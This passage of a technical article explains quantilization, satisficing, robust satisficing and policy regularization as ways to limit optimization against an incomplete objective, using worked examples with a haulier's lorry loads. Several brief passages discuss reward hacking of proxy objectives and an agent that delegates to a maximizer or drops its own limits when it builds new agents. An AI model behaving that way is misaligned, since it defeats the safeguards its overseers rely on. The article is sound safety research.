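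### Why caution rarely raises the mean

A general result explains the small changes in the mean. The *optimality gap* of a decision is the difference between its true expected value and that of the best possible decision. *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) proves that in smooth problems with large samples, no added caution can improve on the optimality gap of plain empirical optimization. The result covers DRO, penalties on extreme decisions and Bayesian methods.

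The main step of the proof is easiest to follow with a single decision variable. Sampling error makes empirical optimization miss the best decision by some distance e, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. Caution moves the decision by a further distance s. Close to the best decision, and in suitable units, the gap is half the square of the total distance:

½(e + s)² = ½e² + ½s² + es

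Without caution, the gap is ½e². Caution adds ½s², which is always positive, and es, which averages zero but makes the gap more variable. Suppose e is either 1 or −1 with equal probability, and s is 0.5. The gap is then 1.125 or 0.125, with an average of 0.625. Without caution it is always 0.5. Caution helps when s has the opposite sign to e, but the planner cannot tell from the records which way they are misleading.

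Lam's proof covers more than the average gap. In large samples, caution never lowers the expected value of any penalty that grows with the gap at a constant or increasing rate. Statisticians call this relationship second-order stochastic dominance, and it means that even a planner who especially fears large gaps doesn't benefit from the added caution.

The theorem requires several conditions:

- The records are independent draws from the distribution that the decision will face.
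- The sample is large compared with the number of decision variables.
- The chosen decision changes smoothly with the data and with the amount of caution.
- The planner knows which decisions are allowed.
- The amount of caution shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

There is also a technical condition that caution must move the decision in a direction that affects its value.

A 1.1% improvement in logistic regression is consistent with the theorem, which describes only the largest part of the gap. For a sample of size n, the gap is proportional to 1/n. Lam explains that a well-chosen penalty can reduce the average gap by an amount proportional to 1/n². Ignoring constants, that is a hundredth of the gap when n is 100. The same penalty makes the gap vary by an amount proportional to 1/n^1.5, or a tenth of the gap at that sample size, so the planner would struggle to notice the improvement.

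### Whether lower variance is a benefit

Lam also disagrees with Gotoh and colleagues about the value of reducing variance. Lam argues that planners who dislike risk should include that dislike in the objective from the start. The utility function in the portfolio experiment already penalizes uneven returns, so a further penalty on the variance of utility penalizes them again. Lam adds that variance matters less when a planner uses the same decision many times, because the variance of an average over 100 independent uses is a hundredth of the variance of a single use. By this argument, a hospital that diagnoses thousands of patients with one model should care mainly about the mean.

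Gotoh and colleagues want a low variance because it makes a decision less sensitive to mistakes in the model. If rewards are widely spread, a small error in the probability of a very bad outcome can change the average considerably. The two contracts from the DRO example illustrate this. Suppose the haulier takes the steady contract and the share of bad months then changes, by the same amount for both contracts:

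| Share of bad months | First contract earns | Steady contract earns | Realized cost of the steady contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 11.52 | 9.88 | 1.64 |
| 50% (as in the records) | 10.00 | 9.50 | 0.50 |
| 69% | 8.48 | 9.12 | −0.64 |

The haulier recovers the premium if more than about 58% of months are bad. Lam's theorem does not rule out this gain in the mean, because the future would no longer resemble the records. But conditions can also improve, and then the steady contract costs more than £500 a month. If bad months are as likely to become rarer as to become more common, the haulier still loses £500 a month on average by taking the steady contract. To expect a gain, the haulier needs some reason to think the records are too optimistic.

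Both arguments have merit, and which one matters more depends on the planner. A large firm with hundreds of contracts can ignore most of the variance of any one of them, but a haulier who would go bankrupt after two bad months can't. The haulier's objective should include the cost of bankruptcy, as Lam recommends. Gotoh and colleagues' concern about model error still applies to the large firm if the same mistake affects all its contracts.

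### Where caution can raise the mean

Besides changed conditions, Lam lists other situations outside the theorem in which researchers have found methods that beat empirical optimization. With small samples, some inventory-control methods perform better than empirical optimization at every sample size and for every possible value of the unknown demand parameters. When only a few of many variables matter, a penalty can stop the optimizer from relying on the irrelevant ones. Some forms of DRO are equivalent to such penalties and so have the same advantage.

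When the reward changes abruptly rather than smoothly, the gap of empirical optimization can shrink in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n. At n = 10,000, again ignoring constants, that is 0.01 instead of 0.0001. In some of these problems, a form of DRO that penalizes variance restores the faster rate.

Pooling information across many similar problems can also help. A chain with a few weeks of sales from each of its 1,000 shops could move every shop's estimate part of the way towards the chain's average. This resembles Smith and Winkler's correction, with the chain's average as the prior mean.

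The theorem does not cover the choice between options A and B either, because a choice between two separate options cannot change smoothly. The choice also depends on a prior based on information that is not in the estimates, and more data would make that information less important. If B's error fell from 4 to 1, which takes 16 times as many independent measurements, and its estimate stayed at 11, its corrected value would rise from 8.6 to 10.4. The planner would then choose B with or without the correction.

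The theorem also doesn't cover the failures in the knapsack problem, because it assumes that the planner knows which decisions are allowed. If an uncertain weight determines whether a load is allowed, misjudging that weight can do far more harm than making a slightly worse choice within known limits. Power grids have uncertain limits too, so the savings reported for unit commitment are compatible with Lam's theorem.

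Even where the theorem doesn't apply, robustness isn't guaranteed to raise average utility. The later stock returns came from different years and probably from a somewhat different distribution, but robustness lowered mean utility in all three periods. The claim that robust plans often recover their premium is therefore too strong if it refers to average value. A planner needs a specific reason to expect a higher average, such as a severe failure that the nominal plan risks or estimates that differ greatly in quality. Lower variance is easier to count on, and while δ is small, achieving it usually lowers mean utility only slightly.

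## What quantilization and satisficing give up

Anyone who knows the base distribution can calculate in advance how much proxy value a quantilizer gives up. The loss from satisficing is harder to predict, because it depends on which acceptable option the system chooses.

### How a quantilizer chooses

Write D(a) for the probability of action a in the base distribution. To apply the formal definition, which Carey credits to Taylor's 2016 paper, rank the actions by the proxy objective and assign probabilities from the top down:

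- Each action receives D(a)/q, as long as the running total stays within 1.
- The action that would take the total past 1 receives whatever is left.
- All lower-ranked actions receive nothing.

The haulier's dispatchers loaded crates A and B 2% of the time, B, C and D 48% of the time, and only B and C 50% of the time. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 chooses A and B with probability 0.02/0.1, or 20%. The same division would give B, C and D 480%, so that load gets all of the remaining 80%.

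| q | Chance of loading A and B | Average fee | Nominal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | £982 | £418 |
| 0.5 | 4% | £1,064 | £336 |
| 0.1 | 20% | £1,120 | £280 |
| 0.02 | 100% | £1,400 | £0 |

The quantilizer imitates the dispatchers at q = 1 and takes the best action in the base distribution as q approaches 0. It never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, and this limit protects against hidden costs.

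Actions can tie at a quantilizer's cutoff. Carey's definition orders tied actions arbitrarily, whereas *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shares the leftover probability between them in proportion to the base distribution. The average fee is the same either way, but the hidden cost may differ. Crates A and D earn £1,050, the same as B, C and D, but crate A holds the solvent. Suppose eight of the dispatchers' 48 loads of B, C and D had been A and D instead. At q = 0.1, sharing in proportion gives A and D a 13% chance, while an unlucky ordering gives them 80%.

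### The average of the top fraction

On average, a quantilizer earns the mean score of the top fraction q of the base distribution. If u(p) is the score that a fraction p of base actions exceed, this mean is

(1/q) × ∫₀^q u(p) dp

If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the formula reduces to φ(z)/q. Here z is the score that a fraction q of actions exceed, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. At q = 0.1, z is 1.28 and φ(z) is 0.175, so the quantilizer's average score is 1.75.

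A normal distribution has no highest score, so the comparison needs a finite list of options. An optimizer that draws a million actions from the same distribution and takes the best one scores 4.86 on average.

| q | Quantilizer's average score | Nominal cost against the best of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1.5 |

Each tenfold cut in q raises the proxy score by less than the one before. Going from 0.1 to 0.01 adds about 0.9, and the next two cuts add 0.7 and 0.6. Each cut also lets the quantilizer take a harmful action up to ten times as often, but an operator who watches only the proxy score will see only improvement. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, compares the risk setting to a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, until the system fails, which may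 happen suddenly.

The percentage cost depends on how widely the base actions vary. Suppose actions from the base distribution earn £1,000 a day on average, with a standard deviation of £50. The best of a million actions then earns about £1,243, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 earns £1,088, which is 12.5% less. With a standard deviation of £300, the quantilizer earns 38% less than the best action.

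### Where good actions are rare

In some tasks, a handful of actions are worth far more than the rest. A simple model is a Pareto distribution in which every score is at least 1 and the fraction of actions that score above x is 1/x². The average score is 2, and the top fraction q averages 2/√q, which is 6.3 at q = 0.1 and 63 at q = 0.001. The best of a million actions averages about 1,770.

At the other extreme, if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, many actions are almost as good as the best one, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages 0.95.

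The following table shows the share of the possible gain that a quantilizer obtains for each of the three distributions. The possible gain is the difference between the base distribution's average and the best of a million draws.

| q | Evenly spread scores | Normal scores | Pareto scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 16% | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 55% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 69% | 3.5% |

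A quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives up a tenth of the possible gain in the first case and nearly all of it in the last. A single figure for how much quantilization gives up would therefore mean little without a description of the task.

The same contrast appears in tasks that either succeed or fail. If a fraction s of base actions succeed, a quantilizer always succeeds when q is no larger than s, and otherwise succeeds with probability s/q. Suppose people steering a robot by remote control succeed in making coffee half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 then makes coffee every time, with no loss of nominal performance. But if only one human attempt in a billion would solve a mathematical problem, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 solves it one time in a million. Quantilization therefore sacrifices little performance on tasks that people already do fairly well, but a lot on tasks that people cannot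 do, which are often the reason for wanting a powerful AI system.

### The choice of base distribution

A better base distribution can reduce the loss more than a smaller q can. In the normal example, suppose training raises the average score of the people the system imitates from 0 to 1. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's score rises from 1.75 to 2.75. This gain is slightly larger than the gain from cutting q tenfold, and it doesn't relax the limit on harmful actions as a smaller q would.

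Training may also make people more alike, which has the opposite effect. If the trained group averages 1 but has a standard deviation of only 0.5, it is still the better base at q = 0.1, where it yields 1.88. At q = 0.001 it yields 2.68, while the untrained group yields 3.37 because its rare successes are more extreme.

Quantilizers with the same q can behave very differently if their base distributions differ. There are 12 ways to load the lorry within 10 tonnes, including leaving it empty. If the base distribution makes all 12 equally likely, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 earns £1,250 on average, a nominal cost of £150, and sends out the solvent 83% of the time. If the base distribution is the dispatchers' habits, it earns £1,078, a cost of £322, but sends out the solvent 8% of the time.

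A uniform base gives up little here only because the lorry has so few possible loads. Nearly all random motor commands would just make a robot twitch, so a quantilizer that used them as its base would need a very small q to achieve anything.

Changing q may not recover all of the loss. The dispatchers never loaded crates A and C together, so no quantilizer based on their habits can choose that load, even though it earns £1,300. If they had never loaded A and B together either, the average fee could not rise above £1,050 at any q.

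Most proposals take the base distribution from human behaviour, which causes practical difficulties. A very accurate model of a person might predict one action with a probability of 99.9%. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then take that action at least 90% of the time, because the combined probability of all other actions can rise from 0.1% to at most 10%. Small data sets cause a different problem. Carey's pinball data contain 380 recorded games, so the top 1% is about four games.

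*Embedded Agency* lists where a trusted distribution would come from among the unanswered questions about quantilization. LessWrong's reference entry *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design. In a discussion in Forethought's newsletter, a researcher who favours risk-averse AI calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Carey did train approximate quantilizers, but only for simple simulated tasks and a video game.

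### Many decisions in a row

According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. In a small example, a player names a number between 0 and 1 in each of two games and earns that amount, and the base distribution picks both numbers uniformly at random.

If the player quantilizes each game separately with q = 1/8, both numbers are above 0.875 and the total averages 1.875 out of a possible 2. But the base distribution produces such a pair only one time in 64, so quantilizing makes each of these pairs 64 times as likely. If the player instead applies q = 1/8 to the pair as a whole, the player chooses from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Each of these becomes only eight times as likely, and the total averages 1.67.

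The difference becomes much larger with more decisions. If there are 100 independent decisions, each with normally distributed scores as before, the total score has a standard deviation of √100, or 10, so the top tenth of complete plans averages 17.5.

| Rule | Largest factor by which a plan can become more likely | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 for every decision | 10¹⁰⁰ | 175 |
| q = 0.1 for the whole plan | 10 | 17.5 |
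| q = 0.977 for every decision | 10 | 5.5 |

If the designer requires a factor of 10, quantilizing the whole plan gains three times as much as quantilizing each decision. That is still only 0.175 per decision, a tenth of the gain from quantilizing a single decision at the same q. Over a long enough run, a system under this limit would hardly do better than the people it imitates.

Quantilizing each decision separately may be acceptable if each decision has its own hidden harm and these harms add up. With q = 0.1, each expected harm rises at most tenfold, so the expected total does too. This limit can fail when harm depends on a combination of decisions. For example, a program might buy or sell one share every minute, with both equally likely under the base distribution. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as software.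 Even if no single trade is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, the trades together could spell out a harmful program.

There is an intermediate approach for systems that move between a limited number of states. It assumes that the hidden penalty depends only on which state the system is in. The designer scores a complete policy, meaning a rule for what to do in every state, by

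average reward − η × (largest ratio of time spent in a state under the policy to time spent there under the base policy)

Here η (eta) is the largest average penalty that the designer believes the base policy might incur. Suppose the dispatchers' lorries spend 2% of their time on an unpaved short cut, and a new policy would raise this to 10%. If no other state has a larger ratio, the largest ratio is 5, however many turns led to the short cut. If η is £100 a day, the new policy must earn over £400 a day extra to be worth adopting.

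A policy that maximizes this score is called *quantilal*. Linear programming can find one in polynomial time, so the computation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The policy may have to choose at random in some states, which an ordinary optimal policy never needs to do. This approach would cover the share-trading program only if the state included the complete record of trades, and a record of a million trades has 2^1,000,000 possible values.

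### Quantilizers and short descriptions

One objection to quantilization is that a quantilizer performs about as well as an ordinary optimizer that can use only strategies with short descriptions. If a strategy takes n bits to write down, randomly generated bits will produce it about once in 2ⁿ attempts. A quantilizer that draws from random strategies with q near 2⁻ⁿ therefore does at least as well as the best n-bit strategy.

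Conversely, an optimizer could use a pseudo-random number generator to list strategies in a fixed order. About one in 2ⁿ of them belongs to the top fraction 2⁻ⁿ, so the first such strategy appears near position 2ⁿ, which takes about n bits to write down. The two systems are thus equally capable, apart from a fixed number of extra bits. By this argument, anyone who doubts that limiting an AI system's output would make it safe should also doubt quantilization.

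The objection is much weaker if the base distribution is human behaviour, because the quantilizer then selects from things that people would actually do. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 is equivalent to an imitator of humans plus an optimizer that controls two bits of the imitator's randomness. With q = 0.001 the optimizer controls about ten bits, enough to pick a very good human attempt out of a thousand. This limits both the harm and the gain. The objection remains strong for a designer who has no human examples, uses random strategies as the base and needs a q of perhaps 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to get useful results.

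### Satisficing to save effort

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term satisficing in the 1950s to describe how people make decisions, not to make their behaviour milder. People rarely have the time or information to compare every option, so they look until they find one that is good enough. They give up some value in exchange for less searching.

Suppose options arrive at random with normally distributed scores, and examining each one lowers the payoff by 0.01. A satisficer stops at the first option above its aspiration level.

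| Aspiration level | Options examined, on average | Average score | Score minus search cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10 | 1.75 | 1.65 |
| 1.94 | 38 | 2.32 | 1.94 |
| 2.33 | 100 | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 3.09 | 1,000 | 3.37 | −6.63 |

The best threshold for satisficing is 1.94. Satisficing at that threshold gives up nothing overall, because no other rule does better after search costs are subtracted. Examining all of a million options would find a score of about 4.86 but incur search costs of 10,000.

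This reason for satisficing weakens as computing becomes cheaper. If examining each option subtracts 0.0001 from the payoff, the best level rises to 3.36. A designer who wants mild optimization has to keep the level low even when searching subtracts nothing, and only then does the lost value result from caution.

A satisficer that draws options at random from a base distribution and stops at the first one in the top fraction q is also a q-quantilizer, because it chooses each option with exactly the probability the definition requires. The search takes 1/q draws on average, which is practical at q = 0.01 but not at one in a trillion. The equivalence depends on the random order, since a program that examines the most promising options first will choose options with quite different probabilities.

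### What a threshold leaves open

If a satisficer's level is fixed, its nominal cost is at most the gap between the optimum and the level. A level of £1,000 limits the haulier's loss to £400. The four loads that qualify earn £0, £100, £350 and £350 less than the optimum. A program that examines loads from the highest fee down stops at A and B, so it gives up nothing and behaves like a maximizer. A researcher who measured a satisficer's cost as close to zero therefore couldn't tell whether it was optimizing mildly with little loss or just maximizing.

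A designer could instead accept any option within 10% of the best attainable score. Among a million options, about 100,000 qualify if scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and about nine if they are normally distributed around 0. With the Pareto distribution, the best option is the only one that qualifies about four times out of five. When a few actions hold most of the value, limiting the loss to 10% can leave almost no room for mild optimization.

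Choosing at random among the acceptable options removes the dependence on search order. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent that explores until it has visited every state at least once, then picks at random from the states whose observed reward reaches a set level and stays there. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the paper sets the level at 1 − √c, where c is the fraction of states that display a false reward. With 1% of states corrupted, the level is 0.9, so the agent gives up at most 0.1 in observed reward. The loss in true reward approaches zero as c does.

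This agent saves no effort, since it has to see every state before choosing. It also protects against harm only when harmful options are a small minority of the acceptable ones. Three of the haulier's four acceptable loads contain the solvent, so a random choice among them would send the solvent out 75% of the time.

MIRI suggests that a quantilizer is less likely than a satisficer to delegate its work to a maximizer, because a base distribution of ordinary actions would rarely include delegating to one. If the probability of doing so is 1 in 10,000 under the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most 1% of the time. *Embedded Agency* points out a related problem, which this limit does not fully solve, that a quantilizing agent has no particular reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents.

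### Aspirations with an upper limit

An aspiration can be a range rather than a minimum. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), an agent must bring the expected totals of one or more measured quantities into a given range, without maximizing any of them.

With a single quantity, the algorithm uses the lowest and highest expected totals attainable after each action. It shifts the desired range up or down to fit between those totals, and shrinks the range if it is too wide. Suppose the haulier wants expected takings of £5,000 to £5,400 for the week. Local deliveries can bring in £3,000 to £4,900, so the range for that action moves down to £4,500 to £4,900. A long-distance contract can bring in £5,500 to £8,000, so its range moves up to £5,500 to £5,900. An agent that chooses between the two with equal probability meets the original aspiration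 on average. It then pursues the shifted range for whichever action it took.

The highest attainable takings are £8,000, so the haulier knows from the start that the nominal cost is between £2,600 and £3,000. The upper limit also prevents the agent from maximizing takings, which it could still do if there were only a minimum. However, the agent could still reach a moderate total by extreme means. The paper proposes applying separate safety criteria to choose among the actions that remain available.

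The same algorithm behaves like a quantilizer under a different rule for carrying the aspiration forward to the next state, but only when there is a single quantity.

### Robust satisficing

Sim, who developed the budget of uncertainty with Bertsimas, later worked with Long and Zhou on a method called *robust satisficing*. The planner sets a target τ (tau) below the nominal optimum and then looks for the decision x that meets it most robustly. More precisely, the planner looks for the smallest number k for which some decision satisfies

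average of f(x, Y) under Q ≥ τ − k × distance of Q from the records

for every probability distribution Q. As before, f(x, Y) is the reward from decision x when the outcome is Y. A small k means that the average reward falls only a little below the target even if the future differs considerably from the records.

Moving the last term to the left-hand side gives the score used in distributionally robust optimization, with k in place of 1/δ. The two methods therefore involve the same trade-off, but here the planner specifies an acceptable result instead of an amount of caution. Many managers would find it easier to name a monthly income than a value for δ.

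The haulier's two contracts earned £10,000 and £9,500 a month on average. If the target is £9,200, with rewards in thousands of pounds and distance measured by relative entropy, the smallest possible k is 9.7 for the first contract and 1.6 for the steadier one. The haulier therefore takes the steadier contract, at a nominal cost of £500 a month. If the target were above about £9,470, the first contract would have the smaller k.

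The nominal cost can't exceed the gap between the nominal optimum and the target τ (£800 here), because when Q matches the records exactly, its distance from them is zero and the average reward must be at least τ.

Unlike plain satisficing, this method determines which acceptable option to take. It picks the one that can tolerate the largest errors in the data, but those errors may have nothing to do with a hidden cost. Suppose the haulier sets a target of £1,000 for the lorry and wants the load that tolerates the largest percentage error in the weights. Crates A and D weigh 8 tonnes together, so they would stay within the limit even if both were 25% heavier than stated. The other acceptable loads can tolerate 11% at most. The haulier therefore loads A and D, which include the solvent.

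## Quantilization as protection against an incomplete objective

A planner can treat a missing term in the objective much as robust optimization treats uncertain data, by specifying which hidden costs are possible and choosing the strategy that does best in the worst case. If the planner knows only a limit on the hidden cost's average under the base distribution, that strategy is a quantilizer. The nominal value the planner gives up by quantilizing is then a robustness premium in the full sense, because it is given up in return for protection against every hidden cost in the specified set.

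### The 1/q bound

Let C(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which is never negative. The action has probability D(a) under the base distribution, as before, and Q(a) under the quantilizer. Since a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely, Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by C(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)C(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the right side is 1/q times the base distribution's. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the people it imitates, and one with q = 0.01 has at most 100 times, as MIRI reports from Taylor's paper.

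The proof does not depend on which actions are harmful or how harmful they are. The haulier's dispatchers send out the solvent on 2% of trips, with a hidden cost of £2,000 each time, so their expected hidden cost is £40 a trip. With q at one half, the bound is £80 a trip. The quantilizer reaches this bound because the harmful load also has the highest fee. If the harm came from loading only B and C, the same quantilizer would avoid it, since that load is in the bottom half.

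### The best guarantee

Carey turns this bound into a guarantee about true performance, assuming that the base distribution's expected hidden cost is at most k. (This k has nothing to do with the k in robust satisficing.) The reasoning is that good teachers may leave something out of their instructions, but they then have to demonstrate it. If the missing term can only lower the value of an action, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least

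average proxy value − k/q

No strategy has a better guarantee than the best quantilizer. Carey credits this theorem to Taylor and proves it by imagining an adversary who sees the strategy and then decides where the hidden cost falls.

For any strategy, there is an action whose probability it raises by the largest factor, 1/q, over the base distribution. The adversary puts the entire hidden cost on this action. If the action has probability D under the base distribution, a cost of k/D gives the base distribution an average cost of exactly k and the strategy an average of k/q. The strategy's worst-case hidden cost is therefore no lower than that of a quantilizer with the same q. Its proxy value is no higher either, because a quantilizer gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the factor 1/q allows before it moves down the list.

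An action with zero probability under the base distribution has no guarantee, because the adversary can make it arbitrarily harmful without changing the distribution's average harm. For the haulier, this excludes loading crates A and C together, which robust optimization chose but the dispatchers never did. Carey points out that the same problem affects many programs that combine optimization with imitation. If a program adds the two scores and chooses the single best action from a continuous range, that action has zero probability under the base distribution, so its hidden harm has no limit.

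### Choosing q

The theorem leaves q open. Here is the haulier's guarantee with k at £40:

| q | Average fee | k/q | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £982 | £40 | £942 |
| 0.5 | £1,064 | £80 | £984 |
| 0.1 | £1,120 | £400 | £720 |
| 0.02 | £1,400 | £2,000 | −£600 |

The best value of q is one half. Lowering q from 1 to one half removes the poorly paid loads of B and C. Lowering it further replaces B, C and D with A and B, which earns an extra £350 but exposes the haulier to a possible £2,000 loss.

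If proxy scores follow a standard normal distribution and k = 0.01, the guarantee is 1.65 at q = 0.1, rises to 1.93 at q = 0.03 and falls to 1.67 at q = 0.01. The average proxy score keeps rising as q decreases.

A formula from risk measurement locates the best point. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a survey of control methods that take risk into account, expresses the average of a distribution's tail as the tail's cutoff plus the expected excess over the cutoff, divided by the size of the tail. Subtracting k/q gives

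guaranteed value = cutoff + (expected excess − k)/q

The best cutoff is the one at which the expected excess equals k, and the guarantee then equals the cutoff. The quantilizer should therefore include an action if its proxy score is higher than the guarantee. For k = 0.01, the best q is about 0.026, with a guarantee of 1.94. The best aspiration level for a satisficer that loses 0.01 for each option it examines was also 1.94. The arithmetic is the same because that satisficer examines 1/q options on average.

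| k | Best q | Average proxy score | Guaranteed value | Nominal cost against the best of a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0033 | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.026 | 2.32 | 1.94 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.45 | 0.90 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.33 | −0.90 | 4.5 |

Like any robustness premium, the nominal cost in the last column rises with the amount of protection.

Underestimating k does more damage than overestimating it. If a designer believes k is 0.01 and sets q at 0.026, but k is really 0.1, the guarantee is −1.48 when it could have been 0.90. If the designer believes k is 0.1 but it is really 0.01, the guarantee is 1.39 when it could have been 1.94. When k is in doubt, it therefore makes sense to choose a larger q than the best guess suggests.

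### The mirror image

Robust planners also work with limits on how much more likely an outcome can become. One standard measure is the *conditional value at risk*, the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives an equivalent definition, the lowest average reward that can result from changing the probabilities of the outcomes without making any of them more than 1/α times as likely.

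A quantilizer's proxy value is the highest average score available to a system that may make no action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. This is the average of the best fraction q of scores, and changing "highest" to "lowest" in the definition gives the average of the worst fraction q. With standard normal scores, the best tenth averages 1.75 and the worst tenth averages −1.75.

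The haulier's choice between two contracts is an example of the robust version. Good and bad months have been equally common, and if α is 0.8, the share of bad months can rise to 62.5% in the worst case. The risky contract then averages £9,000 a month and the steady one £9,250, so the robust haulier takes the steady one.

In robust planning, the cap restricts an opponent who could otherwise choose the worst outcomes. A quantilizer instead applies the cap to itself, and its opponent can put the hidden cost anywhere as long as the average cost under the base distribution is at most k. The two are connected because limiting one's own departure from the base distribution limits the harm such an opponent can do.

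The connection also gives a tighter version of the 1/q bound. The quantilizer's distribution stays within the cap, so its expected hidden cost cannot exceed the average hidden cost of the most harmful fraction q of base actions. Suppose q is 0.1 and hidden costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.02. Their mean is 0.01, and the worst tenth averages 0.019. The 1/q bound is 0.1, about five times as high. A designer who knows something about how hidden costs are distributed can therefore justify a smaller q than one who knows only their mean.

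### A penalty is an adversary

Many AI developers limit optimization with a penalty instead of a cap. They train a system to earn reward, but subtract a penalty for behaving differently from a *reference policy*, which has the same role as the base distribution. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) show in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* that this method, called *regularization*, is equivalent to robust planning against an opponent who alters the rewards.

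With relative entropy as the measure of difference, the system maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × relative entropy between its policy and the reference policy

where a smaller β (beta) means a stronger penalty. For any policy, this score equals the lowest average reward that an opponent can impose by lowering the reward of each action a by an amount Δ(a), subject to

Σ D(a) × exp(β × Δ(a)) ≤ 1

A negative Δ(a) raises the reward. Because of the constraint, the opponent can lower some rewards only by raising others.

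Suppose the haulier uses the dispatchers' habits as the reference policy and sets 1/β at £100. The best penalized policy and the opponent's reply are:

| Load | Dispatchers | Penalized policy | Fee | Opponent's change | Altered fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2% | 53% | £1,400 | −£327 | £1,073 |
| B, C and D | 48% | 38% | £1,050 | +£23 | £1,073 |
| B and C | 50% | 9% | £900 | +£173 | £1,073 |

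The altered fees are all equal, so the haulier could not gain by shifting probability from one load to another. Brekelmans and colleagues identify this as the indifference condition of game theory, which holds when both players have made their best choices.

Brekelmans and colleagues also trained an agent to cross a grid, with a reward of 5 for reaching a pill and a loss of 1 for stepping in water. A stronger penalty for departing from a reference policy made the agent robust to larger changes in reward but lowered the value of the penalized objective. With a weak penalty, the agent behaved almost like an ordinary optimizer. Some earlier work had suggested that a stronger penalty could reduce robustness. They attribute that result to measuring a policy's randomness instead of its distance from the reference policy.

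This protection may not cover the harm the designer has in mind. In the haulier's case, the opponent can never take more than £391 off crates A and B, whatever it adds elsewhere, but the solvent costs £2,000. The penalized policy sends out the solvent on 53% of trips and earns £165 on average after cleaning bills. The constraint also rules out any change that lowers one reward without raising another, and a pure hidden cost is such a change. A designer can still calculate a guarantee against such costs. It depends on the average of exp(β × cost), which a rare and very large cost can dominate, whereas quantilization needs a limit only on the average cost itself.

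Different assumptions about the opponent lead to different penalties. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the true reward has a known correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy and is otherwise unknown. They note that the resulting problem is standard in distributionally robust optimization. Its solution involves a *chi-squared* penalty, based on the average squared ratio between the policy's probabilities and the reference policy's.

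| What the opponent may do | Penalty for leaving the base distribution |
|---|---|
| Add any hidden cost that averages at most k under the base distribution | k × the largest ratio of probabilities |
| Lower some rewards if it raises others enough | Relative entropy, divided by β |
| Choose any reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base distribution | Depends on the average squared ratio |

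Operations researchers use the same measures to define uncertainty sets around an estimated distribution. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) places two of them, relative entropy and the chi-squared measure, in one family.

The appropriate amount of caution depends on which opponent is assumed. Liu and colleagues give a formula for the smallest possible improvement in true reward over the reference policy. For quantilizers with standard normal proxy scores and a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives 0.28 standard deviations of the true reward at q = 0.5, 0.33 at q = 0.3, −0.06 at q = 0.1, and −3.62 at q = 0.01. A correlation of 0.8 would look reassuring in most evaluations, but it does not guarantee that drawing from the top tenth is better than imitating the reference policy. As with quantilization, the guarantee fails completely for actions that the reference policy never takes.

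### When the missing term can be a benefit

So far the missing term has only lowered an action's value. Carey also considers hidden benefits of up to c per action, and the guarantee becomes

average proxy value + c − (k + c)/q

Allowing for hidden benefits has the same effect on the choice of q as raising the limit on hidden cost from k to k + c. The haulier's guarantee at q = 0.5 falls from £984 to £984 − c, but the guarantee from imitating the dispatchers stays at £942, so imitation gives the higher guarantee once c is more than £42.

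People often have good reasons for choosing an action that scores badly on the proxy. Perhaps the dispatchers leave crate D behind half the time to make room for a return load worth £300, which the fee list omits. Imitating them is then worth an average of £1,092 a trip, after accounting for the solvent. A quantilizer with q at one half never loads B and C alone, so it misses every return load and is worth only £984.

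If hidden harm has an upper limit but hidden benefits do not, the best guarantee comes from either full optimization or imitation. A full optimizer can lose at most the largest possible harm on each action, and an imitator can lose at most k on average. Carey shows that every other strategy guarantees at most a weighted average of those two guarantees. If no load can do more than £300 of hidden harm, loading A and B guarantees £1,100, imitation guarantees £942, and the quantilizer with q at one half guarantees £764. The quantilizer's guarantee is lowest because both loads it uses could be £300 worse than they look, while large hidden benefits on B and C keep the dispatchers' average hidden harm within £40.

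If the missing term is unbounded in both directions, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the base distribution does and another less often. An adversary can assign a huge harm to the first action and a benefit to the second that keeps the base distribution's average unchanged, making the strategy's loss arbitrarily large.

| Possible hidden reward | Best guarantee |
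|---|---|
| Harm without limit, benefits up to c | Quantilization (including imitation, at q = 1) |
| Harm up to a limit, benefits without limit | Imitation or full optimization |
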